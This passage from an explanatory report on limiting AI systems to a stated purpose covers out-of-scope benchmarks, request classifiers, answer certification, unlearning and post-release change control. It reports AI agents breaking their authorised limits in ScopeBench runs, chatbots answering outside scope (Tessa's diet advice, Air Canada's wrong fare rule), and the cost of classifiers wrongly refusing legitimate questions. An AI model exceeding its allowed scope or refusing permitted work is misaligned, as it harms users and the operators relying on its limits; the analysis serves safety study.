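All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released stronger ones. *ScopeBench*, a pilot benchmark from September 2026, tests agents on 30 tasks with stated limits. Eight models stayed within the limits in 34.4% to 86.7% of runs. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10 percentage points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 35.6 points higher on staying in scope, but the most capable of the eight models varied widely in how often they stayed in scope. These figures aren't comparable with those from *OffTopicEval*, because an agent can break a limit through its actions without anyone asking it an out-of-scope question. In the same month, Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved a model which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

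*Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) tests requests that fall under several of an organisation's rules at once. A rule may permit or prohibit something, require a check first, require or forbid disclosing information, or send the user elsewhere. A patient might ask, "What does 'bd' mean, and can I skip tonight's tablet?" Plain Letter should answer the first half and send the patient to the ward or a pharmacist for the second. A benchmark that counts only acceptances and refusals can't properly score that reply.

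### Is a harmless answer a safety failure?

*OffTopicEval* penalizes a bank's assistant for answering an algebra exam question, even if the answer is correct. The paper argues that an assistant that answers a forbidden but harmless question "has fundamentally lost control", and that its other safeguards may therefore fail too.

The answer is a failure, because the assistant's instructions forbid it. It is much harder to call it a hazard, since a correct answer about algebra is unlikely to hurt anyone. The benchmark also did not test whether assistants that answer exam questions are more likely to answer dangerous ones. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo et al., 2024) points out that models trained to avoid toxic content will still answer irrelevant questions. A model could therefore do badly on *OffTopicEval* and still refuse to explain how to make a poison.

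The best evidence for the paper's view comes from a two-turn test. Llama-3.3 70B, acting as a human resources assistant, normally refused 99.6% of plain out-of-scope requests, but only 53.0% after it had answered one disguised request. One lapse made others more likely, though the later requests were still only exam questions.

The disguised requests are more worrying than the plain ones because people can disguise a request without meaning to. A patient might write, "My letter says amoxicillin and I've come out in a rash, so what does that word mean for me?" The patient is asking for medical advice, though the message looks like a question about the letter.

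A poor score is good evidence that a system prompt doesn't enforce its exclusions, but weak evidence of how much harm will follow. Plain Letter's developers would learn more from a few hundred out-of-scope questions based on their own hazard table. Most of these should be about symptoms and doses, and the developers could rate the severity of each wrong answer.

### A separate classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts requests, in this case before they reach the main model. In *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) describe two that they built for Singapore's government technology agency. They had no real users yet, so they used GPT-4o to generate more than two million pairs of system prompts and user requests, half of them off-topic. They trained the classifiers, both small models, on part of this data.

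The better classifier caught 99% of off-topic requests (recall), and 99% of its refusals were justified (precision). GPT-4o, given only an instruction to refuse off-topic questions, caught 97% of off-topic requests, and 94% of its refusals were justified.

These precision figures depend on half the requests being out of scope, which would be unusual in a real product. On a balanced test, they mean that the classifier wrongly refuses about 1% of in-scope requests and GPT-4o about 6%. Suppose patients ask Plain Letter 10,000 questions a week and 100 of them are out of scope.

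| | Out-of-scope requests caught | In-scope requests wrongly refused | Justified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 99 of 100 | About 99 of 9,900 | About 50% |
| GPT-4o with instructions | 97 of 100 | About 610 of 9,900 | About 14% |

The classifier is clearly better, but half of the patients it turned away would have asked a perfectly good question.

It would probably do worse in practice because the generated requests included easy cases, such as asking a healthcare assistant for a Python program. The rash question is closely related to the letter, so a classifier that looks for relevance might let it through. The rankings also changed on HarmBench, a public test set, where the classifier that was best on the generated requests caught 83% of the harmful requests and the other caught 99%. Chua and colleagues add that "off-topic" loses much of its meaning if the system prompt is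 as broad as "chat about anything", which is why a classifier needs a purpose statement as much as a tester does.

### Checking the answer

In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) check the answer instead of the request, which lets them prove a limit on what the system will produce. The general model first writes an answer. A small "guide" model, trained only on text from the permitted domain, then calculates how probable that answer is. If the answer is much more probable under the general model than under the guide, the system discards it and tries again. After a set number of failed attempts, it declines to answer.

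The guide never sees the request, so no wording of the request can influence it. For an answer y of N tokens (words or parts of words), this gives a limit that holds for every possible request:

Probability of producing y ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y)

G(y) is the probability that the guide assigns to the answer, T is the maximum number of attempts, and k sets how far the two models may differ per token.

In one of Emde and colleagues' illustrations, the general model gives every token a probability of 0.1. The guide model gives each token 0.05 if the answer is in the domain and 0.01 if it isn't, so the two models differ by a factor of 2 or 10 per token. If the developers allow a factor of up to 5 per token, the system accepts the in-domain answer and rejects the other. If the system makes only one attempt per request, the probability that it gives an out-of-domain answer of N tokens is at most (5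 × 0.01)^N, or 0.05^N. This is below one in a billion for answers of seven tokens or more, but only 1 in 8,000 for three tokens. Emde and colleagues suggest a limit of roughly one in a billion for a system that handles ten requests a second and may give an out-of-domain answer once a year.

The guarantee applies only to each exact answer separately. The same bad advice can be worded in countless ways, and the probabilities of those wordings add up. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate the total, so they test a finite sample of forbidden answers. A guide trained on health text would also accept well-written advice about a rash, or a well-written answer that gives the wrong dose.

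### Training the model to do less

Developers can also retrain the model. Yunis and colleagues compared several methods on a 7-billion-parameter version of Mistral. In one experiment, the model had to perform six kinds of language task, such as summarising, and refuse everything else. The out-of-scope requests in the training data all came from mathematics and programming, but the researchers also tested the model on other kinds of out-of-scope request.

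| Method | In-scope requests wrongly refused | Mathematics and programming refused | Other out-of-scope requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt alone | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning on example answers and refusals | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7% | 100% | 54% |
| Classifier on internal activity | 19% | 100% | 91% |

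Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples, nearly eliminated false refusals. But the fine-tuned model refused fewer unfamiliar out-of-scope requests than the model with a system prompt alone, because it had learned to refuse mathematics and programming rather than everything outside its purpose. Preference training, which shows the model a better and a worse reply to each request, did somewhat better. Circuit breakers alter the model's internal activity on out-of-scope requests so that it cannot answer them properly. They blocked more unfamiliar requests but were hard to tune.

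The last method leaves the model unchanged and trains a small classifier on the model's internal activity. It rejected more unfamiliar requests than any other method, but also more legitimate ones. Results varied widely between tasks, and fine-tuning improved a lot when the examples of refusals were more diverse. Yunis and colleagues therefore recommend starting with fine-tuning or the internal classifier unless the available examples are too similar.

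More recent work also uses the model's internal activity. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) investigates whether this activity can give a reliable and more explainable signal that a request is out of scope. *Steering to Say No* (2026) adjusts the activity in models that handle images and text, and obtained more refusals of out-of-scope questions than fine-tuning did in 41 of 48 settings. *OffTopicEval* also tried steering, on two assistants and three smaller models, and gained 3 to 17 points, but in one case acceptance of in-scope requests fell from 77% to 65%.

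A more drastic approach is to remove every ability except the wanted one. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) trained small models to keep their medical skills but make near-random predictions on everything else. When the predictions are that random, the system replaces them with a fixed refusal. On one set of jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get round a model's safeguards, exclusive unlearning reduced Llama-3.2 3B's rate of harmful answers from 18% to 0.1%. The model's average score on medical multiple-choice tests rose from 42.9% to 44.7%.

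Ordinary fine-tuning on the same medical data had raised the rate of harmful answers from 18% to 60%. A team that fine-tunes a model to specialise it may therefore weaken its safeguards without noticing, and should repeat the general safety tests afterwards.

*On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) gives two reasons why narrowing a model is difficult. A network's skills are spread across many of its parts, so removing parts doesn't cleanly separate the wanted skills from the others. A model may also need broad training to learn a narrow skill, because some skills build on simpler ones.

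Even perfect unlearning of this kind would not prevent the most dangerous of Plain Letter's excluded uses. The model would keep its medical knowledge, so it could still give advice about a rash. The developers can't remove all of that knowledge, because the model needs much of it to explain a discharge letter.

### Choosing between false refusals and scope violations

Developers can make most of these methods stricter, but this usually causes more false refusals. The classifiers that Chua and colleagues built estimate the probability that a request is off-topic, so developers can choose the threshold for refusing it.

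Suppose that a lenient threshold for Plain Letter's question box catches 90 of the 100 out-of-scope questions each week and wrongly refuses 20 in-scope ones, while a strict threshold catches 99 and wrongly refuses 400. The strict threshold prevents 9 more out-of-scope answers but adds 380 false refusals, or about 42 for each answer prevented. It is the better choice only if an out-of-scope answer is at least 42 times as bad as a false refusal.

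Answering an out-of-scope question about a rash could be harmful, unlike writing a poem, because a patient with a serious allergic reaction might take a reassuring answer as a reason to wait. Refusing a legitimate question can also cause harm. For example, a patient who can't find out that "bd" means twice daily may take half the dose. The developers could therefore use a strict threshold for symptoms and doses and a lenient one for everything else.

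The wording of the refusal also matters. A message with the ward's telephone number and advice to call 999 for trouble breathing tells the patient with the rash how to get help, which "I can't answer that" does not. The longer message does little harm to a patient who only wanted an abbreviation explained, so it makes a strict threshold easier to justify.

If a system prompt and a classifier each stop 90% of out-of-scope requests, together they would stop 99% if their mistakes were independent. In practice they stop fewer, because a question disguised as one about the letter may well get past both. Combining them can also increase wrongful refusals. If each refuses a different 5% of in-scope questions, patients get no answer to 10% of them. The developers have to measure both rates on the finished product, with all its layers switched on.

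## When use departs from the purpose: misuse, over-reliance and added functions

Plain Letter's hazard table, tests and safety argument apply to one version of the product, used in one way. After release, patients may start asking it about their symptoms, or stop looking at the original letter. The developers may add a function or switch to a newer language model. After any of these changes, an analysis that was sound at release may no longer match the product or how patients use it.

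### Users ask for something else

Scale AI, which sells safety testing, spent two weeks simulating users' conversations with a health chatbot that a large pharmaceutical company had already released to patients. Doctor, Herring and Gorman describe the results on Scale's website without naming the client, and sort the failures by whether they fell within the chatbot's designed scope. Within that scope, the chatbot gave health answers that were clinically wrong, inconsistent or unsuitable for the circumstances the user had described. It also failed in ways unrelated to its purpose, and the most serious failures overall were cases where it should have refused but didn't.

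Sorting failures this way helps a team decide what to fix. If the chatbot gives a wrong answer about a medicine, it breaks a requirement the team already has, so the team needs better answers or a stricter test. If the chatbot answers a question it should have refused, there may be no written requirement against it, because nobody thought to put that question in the hazard table.

Doctor and colleagues mainly blame a mismatch between the questions companies test and the ones people ask. A typical company adapts a general model to its own material, confirms that it answers the intended questions accurately, and puts its policy in the system prompt. These steps don't show how the chatbot will respond to someone in a crisis. A trusted brand can also attract misuse by giving the chatbot more authority, and well-meaning users can encounter harm by accident.

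They consider an instruction such as "discuss only approved medication information" too general to work. They want a policy that lists which types of question the model may answer, should redirect to a health professional and must refuse. Under such a policy, Plain Letter's question box would answer "What does 'bd' mean?" and respond to "Can I take this with ibuprofen?" with the pharmacist's number. It would refuse a question about taking an overdose and give the number of a crisis line. The model also has to keep refusing over a long conversation. Most users carry on after being refused once, and some raise a forbidden topic only after many harmless messages, so a test made up of single questions would miss both behaviours.

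Scale has an interest in finding problems that its service can detect, and it does not report a failure rate. Even a failure rate would not show how often real patients encounter these failures, because the testers chose the questions. The test is still reasonable evidence that a company with plenty of money and regulatory experience can release a chatbot that fails outside its scope.

Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, reserves the term "AI misuse" for users who intend to cause harm, whereas the safety standards also count innocent mistakes. The difference matters when a team chooses its controls. Blocking abusive accounts may stop an attacker, but most patients who ask Plain Letter about a rash mean no harm and need to be directed to useful help.

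### Users rely on the output more than the statement assumes

Plain Letter's safety argument rests on a guess that one patient in five ignores the original letter. If patients come to trust the rewrites and more of them stop checking the original, each omission becomes more likely to injure someone, even if the model omits no more than before. Better accuracy could contribute to this if it makes checking seem pointless.

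Air Canada had a similar problem with its website chatbot. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page on which the airline ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt booked two flights and applied within the 90 days, but did not get the refund.

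In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers, and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. Rivers (2024), deciding the claim for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, rejected both arguments. He held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He found Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot reasonable and awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

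The question was clearly within the chatbot's scope, and linking to the correct answer did not excuse giving a wrong one. But the ruling doesn't establish that a disclaimer would have failed. Air Canada referred to terms in its tariff but never produced them, so Rivers found only that the airline had not proved a contractual defence. Plain Letter's supplier might be in a stronger position, because it tells patients that the original letter remains the hospital's instruction.

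Calling users "over-reliant" is slightly unfair because it judges them against an assumption the provider made about them. If most people predictably don't check the source, the provider should change the assumption.

It is hard to tell from incident reports how common this is. Hoffmann derived six mechanisms of harm from more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on press reports, and checked them against a random sample of 200. One is the failure of human oversight, which she argues performance standards and testing won't fix. She also notes that some harms, such as over-reliance's effect on education, rarely appear as separate incidents. In the radiotherapy study described earlier, the highest-scoring failure was staff skipping their own quality checks, but the experts scored it by judgement, not by counting skipped checks. Plain Letter's developers would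 have to measure reliance in their own product.

### The provider adds a function

Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, could originally send only replies that people had written in advance. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the design team, explained that the team did not consider AI ready for these users (Michigan Public, *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice*, 2023). The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, funded the work, and a company called Cass operated the chatbot. NEDA's chief executive described Tessa's purpose as delivering a programme called Body Positive, according to an account in the AI Incident Database.

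In 2022 Cass added a generative AI question-and-answer feature to its system, which allowed Tessa to compose new replies. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. When she pressed for details, it replied that she could lose 1 to 2 pounds a week by eating no more than 2,000 calories a day, with a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. This would be ordinary advice on a slimming website, but as Maxwell pointed out, focusing on weight loss makes an eating disorder worse.

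Cass and NEDA disagree about whether NEDA had agreed to the change. Michiel Rauws, who founded and runs Cass, told reporters that NEDA's contract covered it. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, replied that Cass had never told the charity about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it. NEDA told Cheddar News that the arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming" (*How chatbots are replacing humans on eating disorder help line*).

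Whoever is right, the upgrade removed Tessa's main safety control. An analyst could have read every reply the original chatbot could give and would have had no reason to list "invents diet advice" as a hazard. The designers' studies had tested only the prewritten version, so they were no longer evidence about the chatbot Cass was running.

Tessa's stated purpose, however, was still to deliver Body Positive, so a review triggered only by edits to that purpose would have missed the upgrade. This is a good reason to follow MHRA's advice and describe the product's structure and function in the statement. A clause such as "Tessa sends only replies that the design team has written" would have made it obvious that the upgrade conflicted with the statement.

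Tessa's audience may also have changed. NEDA was closing its telephone helpline, and in March 2023 Thompson told its volunteers that the charity would begin to pivot towards Tessa. She later said that people had conflated two separate decisions. But some people who would have called the helpline were probably already ill, and Tessa, a prevention programme, was not meant to replace the help they had lost.

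### Which changes reopen the analysis

A team can't repeat its whole analysis every time it changes a button, so it needs a rule for deciding how much to redo. For each proposed change, Plain Letter's developers can first ask whether every clause of the purpose statement is still true, and then whether their evidence was gathered on the same product they are about to release.

| Proposed change | Effect on the statement | What the developers redo |
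|---|---|---|
| Larger type on the screen | None | A check that both texts still appear |
| A newer language model | None | Every test that involves the model |
| A limit of 350 words instead of 250 | One clause changes | The hazards of that clause, and tests on long letters |
| Letters from maternity services | The population and inputs change | The hazard table, requirements and tests for those letters |
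| A box for questions | A new function | The whole analysis |

Switching to a newer model is the easiest change to overlook because the statement of intended purpose stays the same. But the 3,000 letters without an omission were evidence about the old model. The new one may be better at nearly everything and still omit the last medicine on a long list. If the supplier withdraws the old model, the developers may not be able to choose when to switch.

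They could save time by running the new model on the same 3,000 letters if they have not used those letters to adjust their instructions.

Added functions cause more trouble when they arrive one at a time, a pattern MHRA warns about as function creep. A developer might add a question box, then reminders, then a check for drug interactions, and each might look like a small extension of the previous version. Comparing each version with the original statement of intended purpose shows the total change.

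### Agreeing on changes in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device generally has to apply to the FDA again before selling the new version. This slows updates to software that improves with new data. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer describe future changes in its original application, so that the FDA can authorise them together with the device.

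FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three documents. The first lists the specific changes planned. The second, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test each change against fixed criteria and release the update. The third, the impact assessment, covers the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others. Every change must keep the device within its intended use.

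When the manufacturer later wants to make a change, it works through the following steps:

1. It checks whether the plan lists the change. If not, it follows the ordinary rules, under which a significant change needs a new application.
2. If the plan lists the change, the manufacturer follows the protocol. If it can't, or if the new version fails the tests, it may not release the change under the plan.
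3. If the new version passes, the manufacturer releases it, records the change, and updates the labelling and informs users as the plan requires.

The FDA's invented examples show where it draws the line.

| Device | Allowed under its plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable patients in intensive care | Retraining that reduces false alarms and keeps sensitivity within a set margin | A claim to predict instability before it begins |
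| Skin lesion software for primary care providers | Two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
| X-ray software that flags misplaced feeding tubes | Higher sensitivity, and more X-ray machines | Detection of collapsed lungs |

In the last example, the software detects collapsed lungs exactly as well as it detects misplaced tubes, using the same image database, but it still needs a new application because the plan did not include that function. In another example, a manufacturer retrains ventilator software for a new group of patients, a change listed in its plan, but also needs a new application because it has to judge the results against a different reference standard.

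The FDA replaced this guidance in August 2025. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) reports that changes outside the plan still require a new submission. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* adds that a plan does not permit new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. A company that builds on somebody else's language model may find this difficult, because it can't describe in advance a model its supplier hasn't announced. Guerrieri (2025), in the mental health device slides *FDA Perspective*, lists a question to consider about how specific a plan can be for generative AI.

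The EU's AI Act has a comparable rule. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment unless the provider defined the modification during the first assessment. The Act does not specify how detailed that definition must be.

### A real update under a plan

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, from CT scans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update that the manufacturer made under a change plan. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and a measure of lung capacity. If that information is missing, the software uses version 1 instead.

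The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6%, which is three more patients detected, and specificity rose from 86.6% to 88.0%. Neither gain was statistically significant, but the plan required only that version 2 meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original device and be less than 10 percentage points worse than version 1. The study's thresholds were 30% for sensitivity and 80% for specificity, and the lower ends of version 2's confidence intervals were above both. The 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, so version 2 also passed the comparison with version 1.

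The plan worked as intended, since the developers made one change they had specified beforehand and tested it against criteria fixed in advance. However, the 10-point margin was generous, because a loss of 10 points would mean missing about eight more of the 83 patients. Some of the researchers also work for the manufacturer.

A margin like this could also let performance decline over several updates. If three updates each lost 4 points, each would be within a 10-point margin of the previous version, but the total loss would be 12 points. The FDA recommends comparing a new version with both the most recent version and the original device, and the comparison with the original would reveal the total loss.

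Few manufacturers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had one. The researchers who did the count call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity but could not identify the barriers to using the plans.

### Signals that should reopen the analysis

A change plan covers changes the manufacturer makes, but patients can change how they use a product without telling anyone. Official reporting systems may not detect this. *AEGIS*, a proposal for overseeing medical AI after release, points out that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture gradual degradation, because it is not a reportable event. Developers therefore need their own signals, and should set the thresholds before release so that they aren't tempted to raise them after a week of poor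 results.

In an example with invented figures, twenty hospitals use the version of Plain Letter with a question box. Each week it rewrites 14,000 letters, half of which contain a medicine change, and patients ask 10,000 questions.

| Signal | Normal week | Threshold | What the team reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope questions | 100 (1%) | More than 150 (1.5%) for two weeks | The misuse table and the limits on questions |
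| Patients who open the original when a medicine changes | 85% | Below 80% for two weeks | The assumption about checking, and the limit on omissions |
| Complaints about content | 5 | Any confirmed wrong dose or missing medicine | The hazard concerned, and its test |

The 80% threshold comes from the safety argument, which assumes that one patient in five ignores the original. The threshold of 150 out-of-scope questions a week is more a matter of judgement. A normal week would rarely exceed 130 by chance, so two weeks at 150 are unlikely to be a false alarm.

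Counting refusals would be a poor way to measure the first signal. With the classifier described earlier, Plain Letter would refuse 99 of the 100 out-of-scope questions in a normal week, along with about 99 legitimate ones. If out-of-scope questions doubled to 200, total refusals would rise by only about half, from 198 to 296. Somebody has to read the refused questions to find out how many were out of scope. They should also read a random sample of the answered questions, since any out-of-scope questions the classifier missed will be among them.

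Suppose that patients ask 180 out-of-scope questions in week 9 and 210 in week 10, and the share who open the original falls to 74%. Complaints stay at five. The team reads the questions and finds that many are about combining medicines. The supplier has just sent hospitals a poster that reads "Ask Plain Letter about your medicines". An objective observer could now conclude that advice on medicines is part of the purpose. The supplier must either withdraw the poster or change the statement and analyse the new function.

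The fall to 74% needs a separate response. Based on the earlier guesses, an omission rate of 1 in 1,000 would now lead to 1.3 injured patients per 100,000 letters that contain a medicine change, and the hospital accepts at most 1. The developers could aim for an omission rate of 1 in 1,300, and demonstrating it would take about 3,900 test letters without an omission. It might be easier to put the original's list of medicines at the top of the screen and see whether more patients read it. Even then, some patients may open the letter without reading it, so the true rate of checking is probably lower than the figure the portal records.

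The steady number of complaints offers little reassurance. At 1 omission in 1,000, about seven patients a week would receive a rewrite with a missing medicine change, and most would not notice. If one in fifty noticed and complained, the team would hear about an omission roughly once every seven weeks. A single confirmed case should therefore be enough to start a review.

Tessa's operators had earlier warnings of this kind. In October 2022 NEDA passed on screenshots in which Tessa recommended "healthy" snacks over crisps, and the wording was soon removed. Rauws attributed it to prewritten text, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. A proper record of changes could have settled the dispute. Early in 2023, according to Rauws, the generative feature gave an answer outside NEDA's guidelines, and Cass dealt with that as well. Each time, the operators appear to have treated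 the complaint as a problem with one answer. If a complaint about diet advice had automatically reopened the analysis, someone would have had to ask, months before Maxwell tried the chatbot, where the answer came from.

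## How the analysis differs for a general-purpose chatbot

Plain Letter's question box and a general-purpose chatbot might run on the same language model and receive the same message, "Can I take ibuprofen with this?" The question is ordinary use for the chatbot but out of scope for Plain Letter, which explains letters and does not advise on combining medicines. An analyst has much less information to work from when assessing the chatbot.

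### One question, analysed twice

Plain Letter's analyst knows that "this" is a medicine in a discharge letter and that the person asking is an adult who has recently left hospital. The correct reply is the pharmacist's telephone number with no opinion on ibuprofen, so even an accurate "no" counts as a failure. The two main hazards are that the box could answer anyway and be wrong, and that the patient could take the tablet without ringing. The developers can test for wrong answers by collecting 300 wordings of the question and checking that every reply gives the number. If all 300 do, the failure rate for such wordings is probably below 1%.

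When a user asks the chatbot, "this" could be an antibiotic, a blood thinner, a glass of wine or a photograph of an unlabelled tablet. The right answer also depends on whether the user has had a stomach ulcer, has weak kidneys or is pregnant. Suppose 1,000 people ask the question and ibuprofen would be dangerous for 100 of them. A chatbot that always answers "yes" is right 90% of the time but endangers 100 people. One that always refers people to a pharmacist endangers very few, but doesn't help the 900 who could safely take ibuprofen. A good pharmacist would ask what "this" is and whether the person has ulcers, kidney problems or other medicines. A tester could require the chatbot to do the same, but would have to decide how many questions are enough, because the provider hasn't specified that.

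| | Plain Letter's question box | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Population of inputs | Questions from adult patients about one discharge letter | Any message from anybody, with or without a letter |
| Correct answer | The pharmacist's number | Depends on the medicine and the person, and may be another question |
| Knowledge of the user | An adult who has just left hospital, and the contents of the letter | Whatever the user has typed or connected |
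| Completeness of the hazard list | Analysts can check it against every clause, though they can't prove it complete | There are no clauses to check, and new uses keep adding hazards |
| Available remedies | Redirect the question, or remove the box | Improve the answers or ask more questions; blocking the topic would remove an ordinary use |
| Responsibility for context | The supplier and the hospital, which choose the patients and letters | Mostly the user, who may not know which facts matter |

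Who is responsible for providing context matters most for the patient with the ulcer. Plain Letter's developers can read in the letter that the doctor stopped ibuprofen. The chatbot has this information only if the patient mentions it, and a patient who knew that the ulcer mattered might not have needed to ask.

Plain Letter is easier to analyse than a general-purpose chatbot, partly because it is a narrow feature that leaves the difficult question to somebody else. It is not necessarily more useful. A pharmacist's number is little help at midnight, and a chatbot that asks good questions might serve the patient better.

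### Khlaaf's case for an operational design domain

Khlaaf claims that general models are intractable to assess, and she supports this with a comparison to aviation. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and they have no procedure for certifying a generic vehicle. She thinks it would be as unproductive to start by evaluating a general model for every conceivable task as it would be to try to certify a generic vehicle.

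Her alternative is the extended operational design domain (ODD) described earlier. The examples she gives under its five headings include the following:

| Heading | Examples |
|---|---|
| Application or domain | Human health, law, finance, journalism |
| Users and agents | End users, people whose data the system uses, data labellers, human supervisors |
| Vector | Training data, the model, the interface, monitoring |
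| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, language, pregnancy, race |
| Assets | Data, computing power, staff, money |

An assessor picks one application and one level of the system, such as its design or its operation, then goes through all the headings to look for hazards that arise from their combinations. One of Khlaaf's entries concerns a skin cancer classifier whose training data contain too few people with darker skin. The trigger is using it on such a patient, and the effect is a missed cancer. She rates the entry 2B, meaning critical severity and probable occurrence. The team then adds a control, rates the hazard again, and repeats this until no unacceptable risk remains.

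The lists show why she wants to specify the application first. They contain 17 domains, 8 broad roles and 19 protected characteristics, which make 2,584 combinations even without the vectors and assets. Choosing a single domain reduces these to 152. Many will be irrelevant to a given product, but a team could work through them all in a few days.

A domain such as "human health" is far too broad to replace a purpose statement. It covers the ibuprofen question, a surgeon's question about an operation and a teenager's question about dieting, which have different users and different correct answers. Khlaaf encourages assessors to add finer categories, but a chatbot's provider would then have to choose which uses to assess, and people would still use the chatbot for the rest. Her argument is a convincing reason to doubt anyone who claims to have assessed a general model completely, but a weaker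 reason to wait for a defined domain before assessing anything, since an assessment of the ten most dangerous uses would still be useful.

### Is safety a property of the model?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument about misuse in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harm is in the linked page or attachment, which is not available to the model, so a model would have to refuse to write any emails to reliably avoid writing phishing emails. Similarly, a model can't detect whether an essay it is asked to write is a student's homework.

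They conclude that one has to specify a context before asking whether an AI system is safe, and that most defences against misuse belong outside the model. Email scanners already catch phishing messages, whoever wrote them. A company that hosts a model can also review hundreds of requests from one account, which gives it far more evidence of bad intent than a single request does.

Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for child sexual abuse material, which they say models should refuse to produce because it is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They also exclude over-reliance on medical advice from their argument and accept that studying the models makes sense in that case. The ibuprofen question therefore supports Khlaaf's case more directly than theirs.

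The best reply to both arguments is that some severe harms depend on what a model can do, whatever its provider says it is for. If the model behind Plain Letter could help somebody make a biological weapon, stating that it is for discharge letters would not reduce that ability. An employee with direct access, or a thief who copied the model, could use it without opening the patient portal. The hazard exists before anybody writes a purpose statement. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* traces this kind of ability to the data used in a model's initial training, which is too large for developers to remove every relevant text.

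Narayanan and Kapoor answer that information about pathogens is already easy to find, and that the hard steps are obtaining materials, growing cultures and spreading the result. This is partly a judgement about the models of early 2024, and it weakens as models get better at helping with those steps. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be certain of never helping an attacker. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, objects more broadly that many policy proposals don't confront the technical and strategic realities of building powerful AI safely.

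Narrow features also inherit the faults of the models they use. If a model tends to confuse "reduce to 2.5 mg" with "reduce by 2.5 mg", the mistake may appear in Plain Letter, in a pharmacy's label checker and in a care home's medicine schedule. Each team could find it separately, but it would take less work for the model's developer to find and fix it once. Cullen (2024) similarly argues in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some interventions belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, and that blanket rules don't help anyone choose between them.

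The two sides are closer than the titles of their essays suggest. To test whether a model could help make a weapon, an evaluator has to imagine who would use it, what skills and equipment they would have, and which step they would use it for. That is a context in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, even though the provider never intended it. An analysis of dangerous capabilities differs from a purpose statement mainly in describing a use the provider fears rather than one it wants.

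### What developers use instead of a purpose statement

Providers of general models do analyse safety, using several methods that each supply part of what a purpose statement would.

The most familiar approach is a list of harm types with a content policy. The provider lists subjects such as self-harm, weapons and fraud, decides what the model may say about each, trains it accordingly, and has testers try to obtain forbidden answers. This works best where the content itself is harmful. Khlaaf objects that a list of possible harms doesn't show how they arise in a particular system or how likely they are. The list misses the ibuprofen question entirely, since no sensible policy would forbid the subject and a wrong answer would look like a normal one.

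Testers usually call their search for forbidden answers "red teaming", a term from computer security. Khlaaf points out that security teams use the term for a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to intruders. Probing a model for harmful output is closer to what engineers call stress testing. A company that has "red-teamed" its chatbot may therefore appear to have tested its defences when it has only collected examples of bad answers.

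Samples of real use come closer to the missing population of inputs. A provider can draw conversations at random, sort them by subject, and write tests for the common and dangerous ones. This would quickly show that people ask about ibuprofen. But if 10,000 sampled conversations contain no example of some dangerous request, the request could still occur in 3 of every 10,000, or 3,000 times a day for a chatbot with ten million daily conversations. Samples also leave out facts that users didn't mention, such as an ulcer, and what users did after reading the answer.

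For catastrophic risks, the leading AI companies use threat models and capability thresholds. A threat model describes how somebody could use the AI model to cause a disaster, or how the AI model could cause one itself. The company sets a threshold at the level of ability that would make this realistic, tests for it, and adds protections when a model reaches it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* compares these thresholds with safety integrity levels, which engineers use for equipment such as emergency shutdown systems. An integrity level is based on a risk assessment and specifies how rarely a safety function may fail, usually under an industry standard. The AI companies set their own thresholds under voluntary commitments, and crossing one doesn't establish how often a model's safeguards may fail.

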